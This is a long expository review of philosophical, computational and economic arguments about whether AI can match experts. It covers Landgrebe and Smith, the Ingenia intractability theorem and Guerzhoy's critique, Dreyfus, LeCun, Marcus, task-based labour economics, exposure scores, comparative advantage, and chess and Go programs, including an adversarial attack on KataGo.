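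The other argument relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10^26 particles in a brain. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to build AI by copying a brain particle by particle. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But a doctor's brain has the same limits, and an exact simulation of it would diagnose as well as she does.

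A machine often does not have to model a whole mind to perform at an expert level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov using a model of chess, without modeling his mind. A program that reads mammograms needs a reliable relation between image features and cancer, which is much simpler than a model of a radiologist. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems are possible, and they count language models among them. They say such models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Their argument is therefore compatible with machines replacing people in a great deal of work. It applies mainly to work that consists of handling unforeseen events, such as running an emergency department.

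Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on tests that are truly new to them, arguing that machines cannot handle token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this claim is false, because language models respond sensibly to many new passages. If they mean new kinds of situation, the evidence is more mixed. They concede that models still progress, though less, on tests designed to prevent contamination from training data, and that flaws in benchmarks do not prove machines incapable.

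### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more limited claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and that a program which behaves like a person could therefore exist. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They name the result after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who has error-free data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

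Ingenia can draw as many samples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. For every situation there is a set B_s of human-like behaviours within the larger set B of possible behaviours. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must do better than that by a margin ε. The margin can be tiny, and may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia is also allowed to fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

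Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this modest task is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow faster than any fixed power of n. When n is 300, a method that takes n³ steps needs 27 million, which a laptop can do almost instantly, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The proof uses a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample pairs a string of bits x with a single bit y. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

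Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone with a Perfect-vs-Chance problem could treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, run her method on some samples, and test the resulting program on fresh ones. He would repeat this enough times to rule out bad luck, then answer "perfect" if the best program did better than a coin flip and "chance" otherwise. This would be a fast solution to a problem that supposedly has none, so her method cannot exist.

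Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built within the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual use but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply this to separate capacities, such as language and reasoning, as well as to whole minds. They argue that building a mind from parts would not help, because a fast way to make and join the parts would also be a fast solution to the original problem.

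Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a gap in the proof. The reduction works only if Ingenia's method can learn whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem contains, but an engineer who wants human-like AI needs a method for just one distribution, that of human behaviour. The proof assumes nothing about human behaviour except that someone can sample it efficiently. One could therefore replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which a neural network learned to do in 2012. The proof could also be adapted to show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

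Guerzhoy argues that the proof establishes only that some distributions cannot be learned by any fast method, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. Whether human behaviour is one of them depends on its structure, and it has a lot of structure. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and the images they see follow regular patterns. A learner designed for such patterns can learn from data on which a blind search would fail. Engineers designed convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, to suit natural images.

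One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption, whose results nobody can learn to predict from examples alone. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the steps people wrote down. Without those steps, he argues, the problem is of little interest, because failing to predict encrypted output doesn't show a lack of intelligence. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI*, a reader reasonably argues that a problem's complexity class is still some evidence of how hard it is, especially if one considers the average difficulty of approximate solutions. Ingenia's problem requires only an approximate solution, but the proof measures difficulty on the worst distribution, not a typical one.

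Van Rooij's side has only partly answered Guerzhoy's objection. He says she has implied that it matters that the proof covers only efficiently sampleable distributions, and replies that this condition still allows distributions unlike anything people do. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without discussing his objection, and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. They concede in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks".

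That concession covers much of what professionals do, because preparing a tax return or reading a scan is a fairly well-defined task. The theorem also sets the wrong target for such work, since Ingenia's program has to do what a person would do, mistakes included, while a client wants the correct answer. Every child learns human behaviour from a limited number of examples, which is another reason to doubt that it is a hard case. Children start with brains that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape, and engineers may need a lot of resources to supply an equivalent, but that doesn't prove the task is infeasible.

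### Dreyfus on skill, body and situation

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI research in the 1960s, when its programs consisted of symbols and explicit rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that human skill does not work this way, because a person has to recognise that a situation calls for a rule before applying it. If recognising this took a second rule, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with a body, needs and a culture that make some things matter. Someone who walks into a restaurant looking for dinner notices the free table and not the number of ceiling tiles, without having to work out which is relevant.

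With his brother Stuart, Dreyfus described the stages by which a novice becomes an expert. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gives her, while an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the engine. The brothers tested this on Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess. Kaplan added up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he was recognising good moves rather than calculating them, though the brothers tested only one player.

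Chess turned out to be a poor example for Dreyfus's argument. Mac Hack, an MIT program, beat him in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion without anything like Kaplan's eye for a position. But Dreyfus was largely right about rules, as the expert systems of the 1980s showed.

Neural networks avoid the regress of rules because they learn from examples, so nobody has to state what is relevant. Language models have also done well on a test that seems well suited to Dreyfus's point. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if the last word were "small". The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentence pairs in 2011 because choosing the right meaning seemed to require ordinary knowledge of the world. By 2019 a language model was getting about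 90% of the original set right.

Dreyfus accepted that networks did not need rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do without a human body and human needs. He and his brother told a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but was separating cloudy days from sunny ones. The argument about generalisation has lasted better than the one about rules. If it is right, machines will sometimes fail in ways no person would, as the medical models did when they stayed accurate without the key information. But that is a claim about reliability, which can be tested task by task.

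Landgrebe and Smith have revived the argument about the body. They write that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, and that nobody could ever provide the data to train a machine in it. This is too strong, because sensors can record what a person's body does even when the person cannot describe it, and engineers already train robots on such recordings. Collecting enough recordings of a nurse's work may still take a long time.

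### LeCun and prediction in the abstract

Other critics expect machines to reach human-level intelligence, but not with large language models. The best known is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. One of his arguments concerns the way a language model writes, one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

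(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 0.001, this probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Models trained with reinforcement learning often check a step and start again. If a model corrected nine of every ten errors, the probability for 1,000 tokens would rise to about 90%. Models have also earned gold-medal scores at mathematical olympiads by writing long proofs, which is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the argument.

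LeCun's other argument is that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world, and that acting in the world requires predicting what an action will lead to. In a paper of 2022 he proposed a different design. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, so a system that has to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on detail. In LeCun's design, one network, the encoder, turns the present scene x and a later scene y into abstract summaries. Another network, the predictor, guesses the later summary from the earlier one and the action a. Training reduces the distance between

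Pred(Enc(x), a) and Enc(y).

An encoder that gave every scene the same summary would make this distance zero while learning nothing, so designers have to add safeguards. To choose an action, the system runs several through the predictor and takes the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested the idea in 2025 with a system called V-JEPA 2. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time. This result is good evidence that his approach works, but not that the other approaches will fail. It also has more bearing on surgery, which depends on how tissue gives way under a blade, than on tax advice. A tax adviser mostly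 has to predict documents, numbers and the decisions of officials, and a language model can read about all of these.

### Marcus and systematic generalisation

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not learn rules that hold for every case. In one early experiment he trained networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 0110 become 0110 and 1010 become 1010 will conclude that 1111 becomes 1111. Marcus's networks tended to produce 1110, because each output unit learned separately and the last one had never needed to produce a 1. Marcus concluded that a mind needs something like the variables of algebra, and he favours hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbols.

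Psychologists use the term "systematic generalisation" for this ability to apply what one knows to every new combination. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks which had learned the command "jump", and had seen other commands used with "twice", almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a network of the kind used in language models on many small exercises in which the meanings of invented words kept changing. It then generalised about as systematically as people did on similar tests. Better training had removed much of the weakness without symbolic machinery, at least for the kinds of combination that the network had practised.

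Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes divided evidence on whether large models can work out what people believe or intend. One study found GPT-4 at or above human level on most of a broad set of tests. Another found that models did much worse when testers reworded the questions adversarially. Both studies date from 2024, so they are more useful for identifying the kind of weakness to look for than for judging the models of 2026.

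Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which researchers at Apple gave models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models' accuracy collapsed once there were enough disks. The rule stays the same however many disks there are, so this looks like the failure Marcus described. But solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics pointed out that the models were running into limits on answer length and could write a short program that solved the puzzle.

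Most people would also make a mistake in a thousand moves, and would do better to write the program. A language model that writes and runs a program uses explicit variables, as Marcus recommends, though they are outside the network. Marcus counts such combinations as support for his view. He may be right about the theory, but employers can already buy them, so his argument is weak evidence that machines cannot do the work.

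### Learning on the job

A new employee becomes more useful every month by learning, for example, which clients are difficult and which rules nobody follows. A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so by default it does not build up this knowledge. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gave this as his main reason for doubting that AI would soon replace most office workers. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away, and giving written notes on her mistakes to the next student.

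Continuing to train the model as it works, the obvious remedy, can damage what it already knows, because a network stores all its knowledge in the same weights. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first set of sums as it learned the second. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, as they do when they retrain a model, but doing that every day for every customer is expensive.

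In practice, developers give models written notes. A model can save a summary of its work to a file and read it at the start of the next task. Some models can also take in a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words, which is about five weeks of experience for an employee who reads and hears 30,000 words in a working day. Notes can let a model draw on much more than five weeks of experience, just as records help doctors treat patients they do not remember. Notes work less well for tacit knowledge.

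Hendrycks and colleagues discount such workarounds, but an employer would care only whether a model with notes makes the same mistake again next month. The answer probably varies by job. Starting afresh each time matters little for a translator who works on unrelated documents, but a manager whose value lies in knowing her colleagues would lose most of that value. Researchers are also looking for designs that do not forget. A Google team proposed one in 2025 in which different parts of the network learn at different speeds, and tested it on models far smaller than commercial ones.

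### Whether every architecture will do

Jaeho Seol, an independent researcher, accepts that the same mental function can exist in different materials, but argues that the arrangement of the material matters. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) criticises the use of a single architecture, the transformer, for text, images and sound. A transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The brain uses different structures for different work. The primary visual cortex has an especially dense fourth layer of cells, while an area that responds to motion has thick fifth and sixth layers. Seol likens the transformer to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that links items in memory, and thinks engineers are using transformers for many jobs that a hippocampus doesn't do. He blames this partly on graphics chips, which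 happen to run transformers efficiently.

Seol writes that multiple realizability does not mean that any structure can realise a function "efficiently, reliably, or at all". His best evidence is for the claim about efficiency. He notes that convolutional networks learned to recognise images from a fraction of the data that later architectures needed. But in 2020 researchers at Google found that transformers overtook the best convolutional networks once they had trained on enough images, up to 300 million, so more data made up for the less suitable structure. A company that has the data and can afford the computing may not care that a better design would need less, but such a design would help in fields with few recorded cases, such as the treatment of rare diseases.

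Bakshi argues that machines lack several independent things, and that no single advance in architecture can supply them all. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Some concern an agent's place in society, such as what an agent must be like to have legal obligations. A machine could draft a contract without meeting that requirement, though the firm would still need someone to answer for mistakes in it. Bakshi admits that human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study. This makes it hard to separate what any general intelligence needs from what people happen to have. The problem is smaller for a single task, because researchers can often compare people with machines that already do it.

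## What economic theory says about which work machines can take

Economists have mostly asked which tasks a machine can do, not whether it has a mind. In the 1980s and 1990s, American employers who brought in computers also hired more graduates. Economists called this skill-biased technical change, but the name did not explain why computers favoured graduates. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) offered an explanation. Its hypothesis became the standard economic account of which work machines can take, and it classed most professional work as safe from them.

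### Routine tasks and Polanyi's paradox

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Their first example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterned cloth by following instructions punched onto cards. They argue that a computer, though vastly faster, also carries out stored instructions that settle in advance what it will do in each contingency. Routine tasks need not be dull or easy, since working out a company's payroll is routine but takes training. Cleaning an office takes much less training, yet it is not routine because nobody has written rules for every object a cleaner might find on a desk.

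To explain why some tasks are not routine, Autor and colleagues drew on Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi observed that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace a driver's skill. The builders of expert systems had met the same obstacle, because they could not program rules that nobody could state. Economists came to call it Polanyi's paradox. Autor and colleagues illustrated it with driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. They also listed medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing people as nonroutine tasks.

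The hypothesis has two halves: computers replace people in routine tasks, and they make people more productive at solving problems and communicating. One equation for output expresses both:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) · N^β,

where R is the routine work people do, C is the work computers do, N is nonroutine work and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the equation adds R and C, a unit of computing replaces a unit of routine labour exactly, and nobody will pay more for routine labour than computing costs. Because it multiplies the sum by N, cheap computing makes nonroutine work more valuable. If β is ½, quadrupling the routine input doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work adds to output. A lawyer who can search the case law in a minute, for example, has more time for the argument.

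Autor and colleagues tested this on descriptions of American jobs from 1960 to 1998. They set the average job in 1960 at about the 50th percentile for each kind of task. By 1998 it had risen to the 62nd percentile for nonroutine tasks that involve dealing with people and fallen to the 44th for routine mental tasks. The changes were very small in the 1960s, before computers spread, and were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. They estimate that the model explains 60% of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998.

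This is good evidence about what computers did before 1998, but it cannot show what later machines would be unable to do. Autor and colleagues were careful to write that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present", and they mentioned neural networks as a technology in development. In a footnote they warned against the mistake that the Susskinds would later call the AI fallacy, pointing out that cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. Later economists were often less careful. Susskind distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that machines are better at routine tasks than at nonroutine ones, from a strong version, that they cannot do nonroutine tasks at all. Most of the formal models use the strong version.

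### Tasks declared out of reach

Susskind collected tasks that economists had called hard to automate and that machines soon attempted. Driving was the favourite example. In 2004 Levy and Murnane wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involved so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind it. A type of driverless car appeared the next year, though Susskind concedes that the early cars had a low level of autonomy. The best known car of 2005, Stanford University's Stanley, won a race along desert tracks with no pedestrians or traffic lights. Robotaxis did not carry paying passengers without a driver until about fifteen years later.

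His other cases vary in strength. Handwriting on cheques is the strongest, because the prediction was already out of date when it appeared. By 1998 a neural network built by Yann LeCun and his colleagues was reading several million cheques a day for American banks, and people handled the ones it could not read. Waiting at tables is much weaker. Economists called it hard to automate in 2013, and later that year two restaurant chains announced they would install 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. But tablets do not carry plates, and customers who use them do part of the waiter's work themselves. In 2015 Autor gave the example of naming a bird's species from a fleeting glimpse, and a bird identification app came out within months. But the app worked from a photograph, so a person still had to find the bird and hold the camera steady.

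Susskind also cites Paro, a robotic toy seal that comforts elderly patients in Japan, as a sign that machines are beginning to share the work of care. Paro cannot wash a patient or lift one out of bed. He also quotes a forecast that the market for nursing robots would grow twenty-five-fold between 2015 and 2035, but a forecast cannot count as evidence that an earlier prediction failed.

The list also leaves out the predictions that held. Autor and colleagues put cleaning in the same category as truck driving in 2003, and people still do nearly all of it. Susskind's cases show that economists were wrong about why such tasks were hard to automate, since machines did these tasks, or parts of them, without anyone first stating the rules. The cases are weaker evidence about timing, because an early machine often did an easier version of the task. A forecaster who based a timeline on Stanley would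 have expected driverless taxis many years too soon.

### Whose rules the machine follows

Economists have explained these surprises in two ways. David Autor, in papers from 2014 and 2015, kept most of the original hypothesis. He argued that engineers got around Polanyi's paradox by building machines that learn from human examples and so infer the rules that people apply but cannot state. On this account, the tasks were more routine than they looked, and the machines uncovered the routine. Remus and Levy (2016) described software that predicts court rulings in this way. A judge may not experience his decisions as following a formula, but a program can infer one from his past cases.

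Susskind accepts that this happens but thinks it explains too little, because a machine may follow rules that no person follows even tacitly, as Deep Blue did when it evaluated up to 200 million chess positions a second. Autor himself described Google's early driverless car as more like "a train running on invisible tracks" than a human driver, because it compared its sensor readings with a detailed map that people had prepared by hand. For Susskind, the test is whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone can compose a routine of any kind that allows a machine to perform it. Whether people can state their own rules for the task has little bearing on this, so routine tasks, whose rules people can state, are a special case of routinisable ones.

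Susskind's account of what machines can do in principle is better than the 2003 hypothesis it replaces, but it predicts less. The claim that machines will take the tasks that are routinisable is close to true by definition unless someone can say in advance which tasks those are. The 2003 hypothesis specified them, which is why Susskind could find cases against it. He says only that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time and will probably be far larger in future than in the past.

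The two explanations lead to different expectations about tasks with few human examples. If machines work by inferring our tacit rules, they need a record of many people doing the task. An operation that surgeons perform a dozen times a year worldwide would then be safe from automation for a long time. Machines would also learn people's mistakes along with their skill, though pooling many experts can cancel out some individual errors. If machines can follow rules of their own, they can also learn from a simulator, a score, or a record of outcomes. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. After less than a day of playing against itself, AlphaZero beat the strongest existing chess program over a hundred games without losing one.

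A program trained on judges' bail decisions learns to decide as judges do, but one trained on whether released defendants came back for trial may learn a rule that no judge follows, and may predict better than any of them. The second program doesn't need examples of good judgement, but it does need outcomes, and courts have these only for defendants whom a judge chose to release.

A lack of examples protects a worker less than Autor's explanation implies, provided that someone can easily check the results. An engineer who designs one-off circuits may have few predecessors to learn from, but a simulator can test thousands of a machine's designs. Someone who advises governments on peace treaties also has few predecessors, and it may take twenty years to find out whether the advice was good. A machine has no easy way to learn that job, either from examples or from checked results. Today's language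 models learn from both human text and checks on their answers, so only research on their internal workings can show how closely the rules they learn match the ones people use.

### Scores in place of a boundary

Applied economists have tried to identify which tasks machines can do by rating them. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, with help from machine learning researchers, classified 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much each required abilities such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk, meaning at least a 70% chance that computers could do the work, perhaps within a decade or two. The growth in American employment since then does not refute this, because they estimated what would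 be technically possible, not how many people would lose their jobs. But their ranking has aged badly in places. They gave writers a less than 4% chance of being automated, and writing is now among the work that language models can do most readily.

In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) assessed the activities within occupations rather than whole occupations. They hired online workers to rate 2,069 work activities from 1 to 5 against 23 statements about what suits machine learning. One criterion was whether a machine could observe a task's inputs and outputs well enough to learn how one leads to the other, which comes close to the test that "routinisable" lacks. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few if any contained only suitable ones, so employers would have to regroup tasks into different jobs to get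 the full benefit.

The ranking of occupations is harder to believe. Concierges came joint top at 3.90 and undertakers scored 3.89, while massage therapists came last at 2.78. The middle half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50, too close together to separate one job from another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that the scores measure only technical feasibility and need updating as the technology changes.

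The score researchers use most today comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, ½ if that would require additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 did much of the rating. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that such a score does not measure whether workers are completing tasks with AI. It also does not distinguish a tool that makes a worker twice as fast from one that replaces her.

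The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the weight of ½ given to tasks that a language model could speed up only with additional software. Suppose a language model alone could halve the time for 30% of a paralegal's work, could do so for another 50% with software that does not yet exist, and could not help with the rest. Her job scores 0.30 if the second group counts for nothing, 0.55 if it counts at ½ and 0.80 if it counts in full. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 scores for the whole American workforce with these three weights. The number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 was 5.5 million at a weight of 0, 36.2 million at the usual ½ and 74.1 million at 1. They regard the weight as a choice that no data can settle, but for a forecast it depends partly on how soon firms will build the missing software.

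Mouchel and colleagues also compared the 2023 scores with Anthropic's published records of which tasks people use its model Claude for. They measured how often a task with recorded use scored higher than a task without it, counting ties as half, so chance would give 0.5. The 2023 scores reached 0.766, but this figure is inflated because Anthropic's measure counts use only for tasks that the 2023 study had rated ½ or more. Among those tasks alone, the figure was 0.543, partly because the scores have just two values in that range. New ratings by seven freely available models, working from updated instructions, reached between 0.64 and 0.67.

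New ratings can change an occupation's score a lot. Mouchel and colleagues produced one version of the ratings using extra evidence about each task, then adjusted it to fit how people use Claude. In that version, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The fall for court reporters seems less plausible than some of the other changes, because a transcription program can do much of their work whether or not customers use Claude for it.

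Records of use are also biased, because each AI company has data only on its own customers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared eleven measures across 22 broad groups of occupations. Those based on Claude agreed closely with one another, but their rank correlations with measures from Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and a survey of the population ranged from 0.43 to 0.79. Occupations with higher exposure also had lower official projections of job growth, but this association shrank by almost half after the data were adjusted so that users matched the workforce. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that recorded use can also understate what AI can do in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt it.

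Exposure scores are also only weakly related to what workers report. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several exposure measures into a corrected score, which had a correlation of 0.28 with the share of workers in each occupation who said in 2024 that they used AI. The same study found that highly exposed occupations had gained jobs in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online during the pandemic. A later fall in those occupations might therefore be partly a return to normal rather than an effect of AI. Exposure scores are useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but too unstable to predict when AI will replace workers in any of them.

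### Comparative advantage

None of these scores includes a price. Robots can fold laundry faster than people, but a cleaner costs less, so few customers buy a robot. Recent economic models therefore drop the fixed boundary. They arrange all tasks along a line, and the cut-off between people and machines depends on how productive each is at a task and how much each costs. In these models, people may keep some tasks even if machines become better at everything.

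Daniel Susskind, who has spent much of his career arguing that economists underestimate machines, accepts this result. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should specialise in the work for which it gives up least. Suppose a machine can produce either 100 reports or 100 letters in an hour, while a person can produce either 1 report or 5 letters. The machine is better at both, but it gives up one report for each letter it writes, while a person gives up only a fifth of a report. If a firm has one machine-hour and ten person-hours and needs 50 letters, the people can write all the letters while the machine writes 100 reports. If the people write reports instead, the machine must spend half its hour on letters, and the firm ends up with 60 reports.

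So the people keep the letters, but their pay is limited. A person writes 5 letters an hour, which the machine could write in three minutes, so no employer will pay more for an hour of her work than 5% of the price of a machine-hour. If a machine-hour costs $300, she can earn up to $15 an hour. If it costs $20, she can earn up to $1. The price of machine time depends on how scarce it is. If manufacturers can keep adding machines cheaply, the price will fall, and her wage will fall with it. The employer also has to explain the work to her and check the results, which could easily cost more than the five letters are worth.

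Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people will have useful work to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. In some of Susskind's own models, wages fall towards zero as workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo reach a more hopeful result, but it depends on the economy continually creating new tasks in which people have the advantage. For the next several years, comparative advantage matters most as a correction to forecasts that assume machines will take a job as soon as they can do it. While machine time is expensive, firms have a reason to save it for the work where they gain most from it.

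### Preferences and moral reasons

People may also keep work because customers want a person to do it. Susskind's best example is chess. After Deep Blue beat him, Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still watch or sponsor human chess. He hoped that a player working with a machine would beat a machine alone, but machines became so strong that it is unclear whether a human partner now adds anything. Human chess still thrived, and by the end of 2022 it was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship match. Spectators want to see what a person can do, which is also why they watch sprinters even though motorcycles are faster.

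Chess is a poor guide to the future of accountants, because clients don't hire them for the pleasure of watching them work. Even a popular game employs few players, since one chess match can entertain millions. Care work could keep more people employed, because a nurse who sits with one dying patient cannot sit with another at the same time. Susskind distinguishes recognising what someone feels, which machines increasingly do well, from feeling it with them, which he thinks no existing machine does. But professionals tend to overestimate how many of their clients want that kind of sympathy. For example, shoppers seemed to value friendly cashiers until supermarkets offered a quicker way to pay.

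A preference for human workers can also give way when machines are much better or cheaper. Someone who would choose a human doctor over an equally accurate machine may change her mind once the machine misses half as many tumours as the doctor or costs a tenth as much. Tastes can shift towards the work of machines, too.

Moral reasons, unlike preferences, concern who ought to do a task, regardless of what the customer wants. Some hold that only a person can be responsible for passing a sentence or firing a weapon, and others that people owe one another human judgement in such matters. Susskind notes that such a limit is firm only for those who care about the process regardless of the result. Anyone who also cares about results must accept that a large enough improvement would justify handing the task over. For example, if machine sentencing cut wrongful imprisonment by 90%, insisting on human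 judges would leave more people wrongly imprisoned.

Even if a firm moral limit reserves a task for people, it may not protect many jobs. The law could require a judge to decide every case and still allow a machine to read the files and draft the ruling. If that let each judge decide ten times as many cases, a court with the same caseload would need a tenth as many judges.

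## Tests on games, examinations and research problems

Games gave researchers their first clear test of whether a machine could beat experts using methods different from theirs, because games have definite results. Later tests used examinations and unsolved problems in mathematics.

### Chess and self-play

Deep Blue could examine 200 million chess positions a second, while Garry Kasparov could examine about three, according to an estimate by the American Physical Society (APS). Deep Blue generated its possible moves, its opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then used a formula to score the final positions on factors such as captured pieces and the king's safety. It worked backwards from these scores to find its best move, assuming that both players would choose the moves that were best for them. A grandmaster can play well while examining only three positions a second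 because she recognises which few moves are worth considering.

Deep Blue still depended on what people knew about chess. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped IBM improve the program's chess knowledge, and the program could draw on a database of openings that grandmasters had played over the previous hundred years. IBM had shown that a machine could use expert knowledge in a non-human way, but not that it could do without that knowledge.

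AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level at all three within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these numbers to look further along the promising moves. Training on the self-play games shifts the probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and the estimates towards the actual results, so the next search starts from better guesses.

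AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Grandmasters examine far fewer still, so AlphaZero was closer to them in this respect than Stockfish was, although nobody had designed it to resemble a grandmaster.

The method does not carry over easily to other work. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well, so each game needs its own training. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself, which was possible only because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. A social worker has no comparable way to try out many placements for the same child.

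### A superhuman program that loses to a trick

Go programs that learned by self-play became far stronger than any person, but people later found ways to beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest. The researchers froze KataGo's weights and trained a second program, the adversary, by rewarding it for winning games against KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary.

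In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary let KataGo build a group in a ring, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo kept playing elsewhere until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help during play.

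Nobody is certain why KataGo misses the danger, but its training is probably part of the explanation. It learned from games against itself, which include only the kinds of positions it tends to produce, and neither side in those games tries to capture a ring of stones. Training lowers the average error over these positions, so a mistake that almost never loses a game barely affects the weights. Another possible explanation is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone, which fails when the stones form a loop. A person who knows the rule can count the empty points whatever the shape. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without any adjustment, so the weakness probably comes from methods they share.

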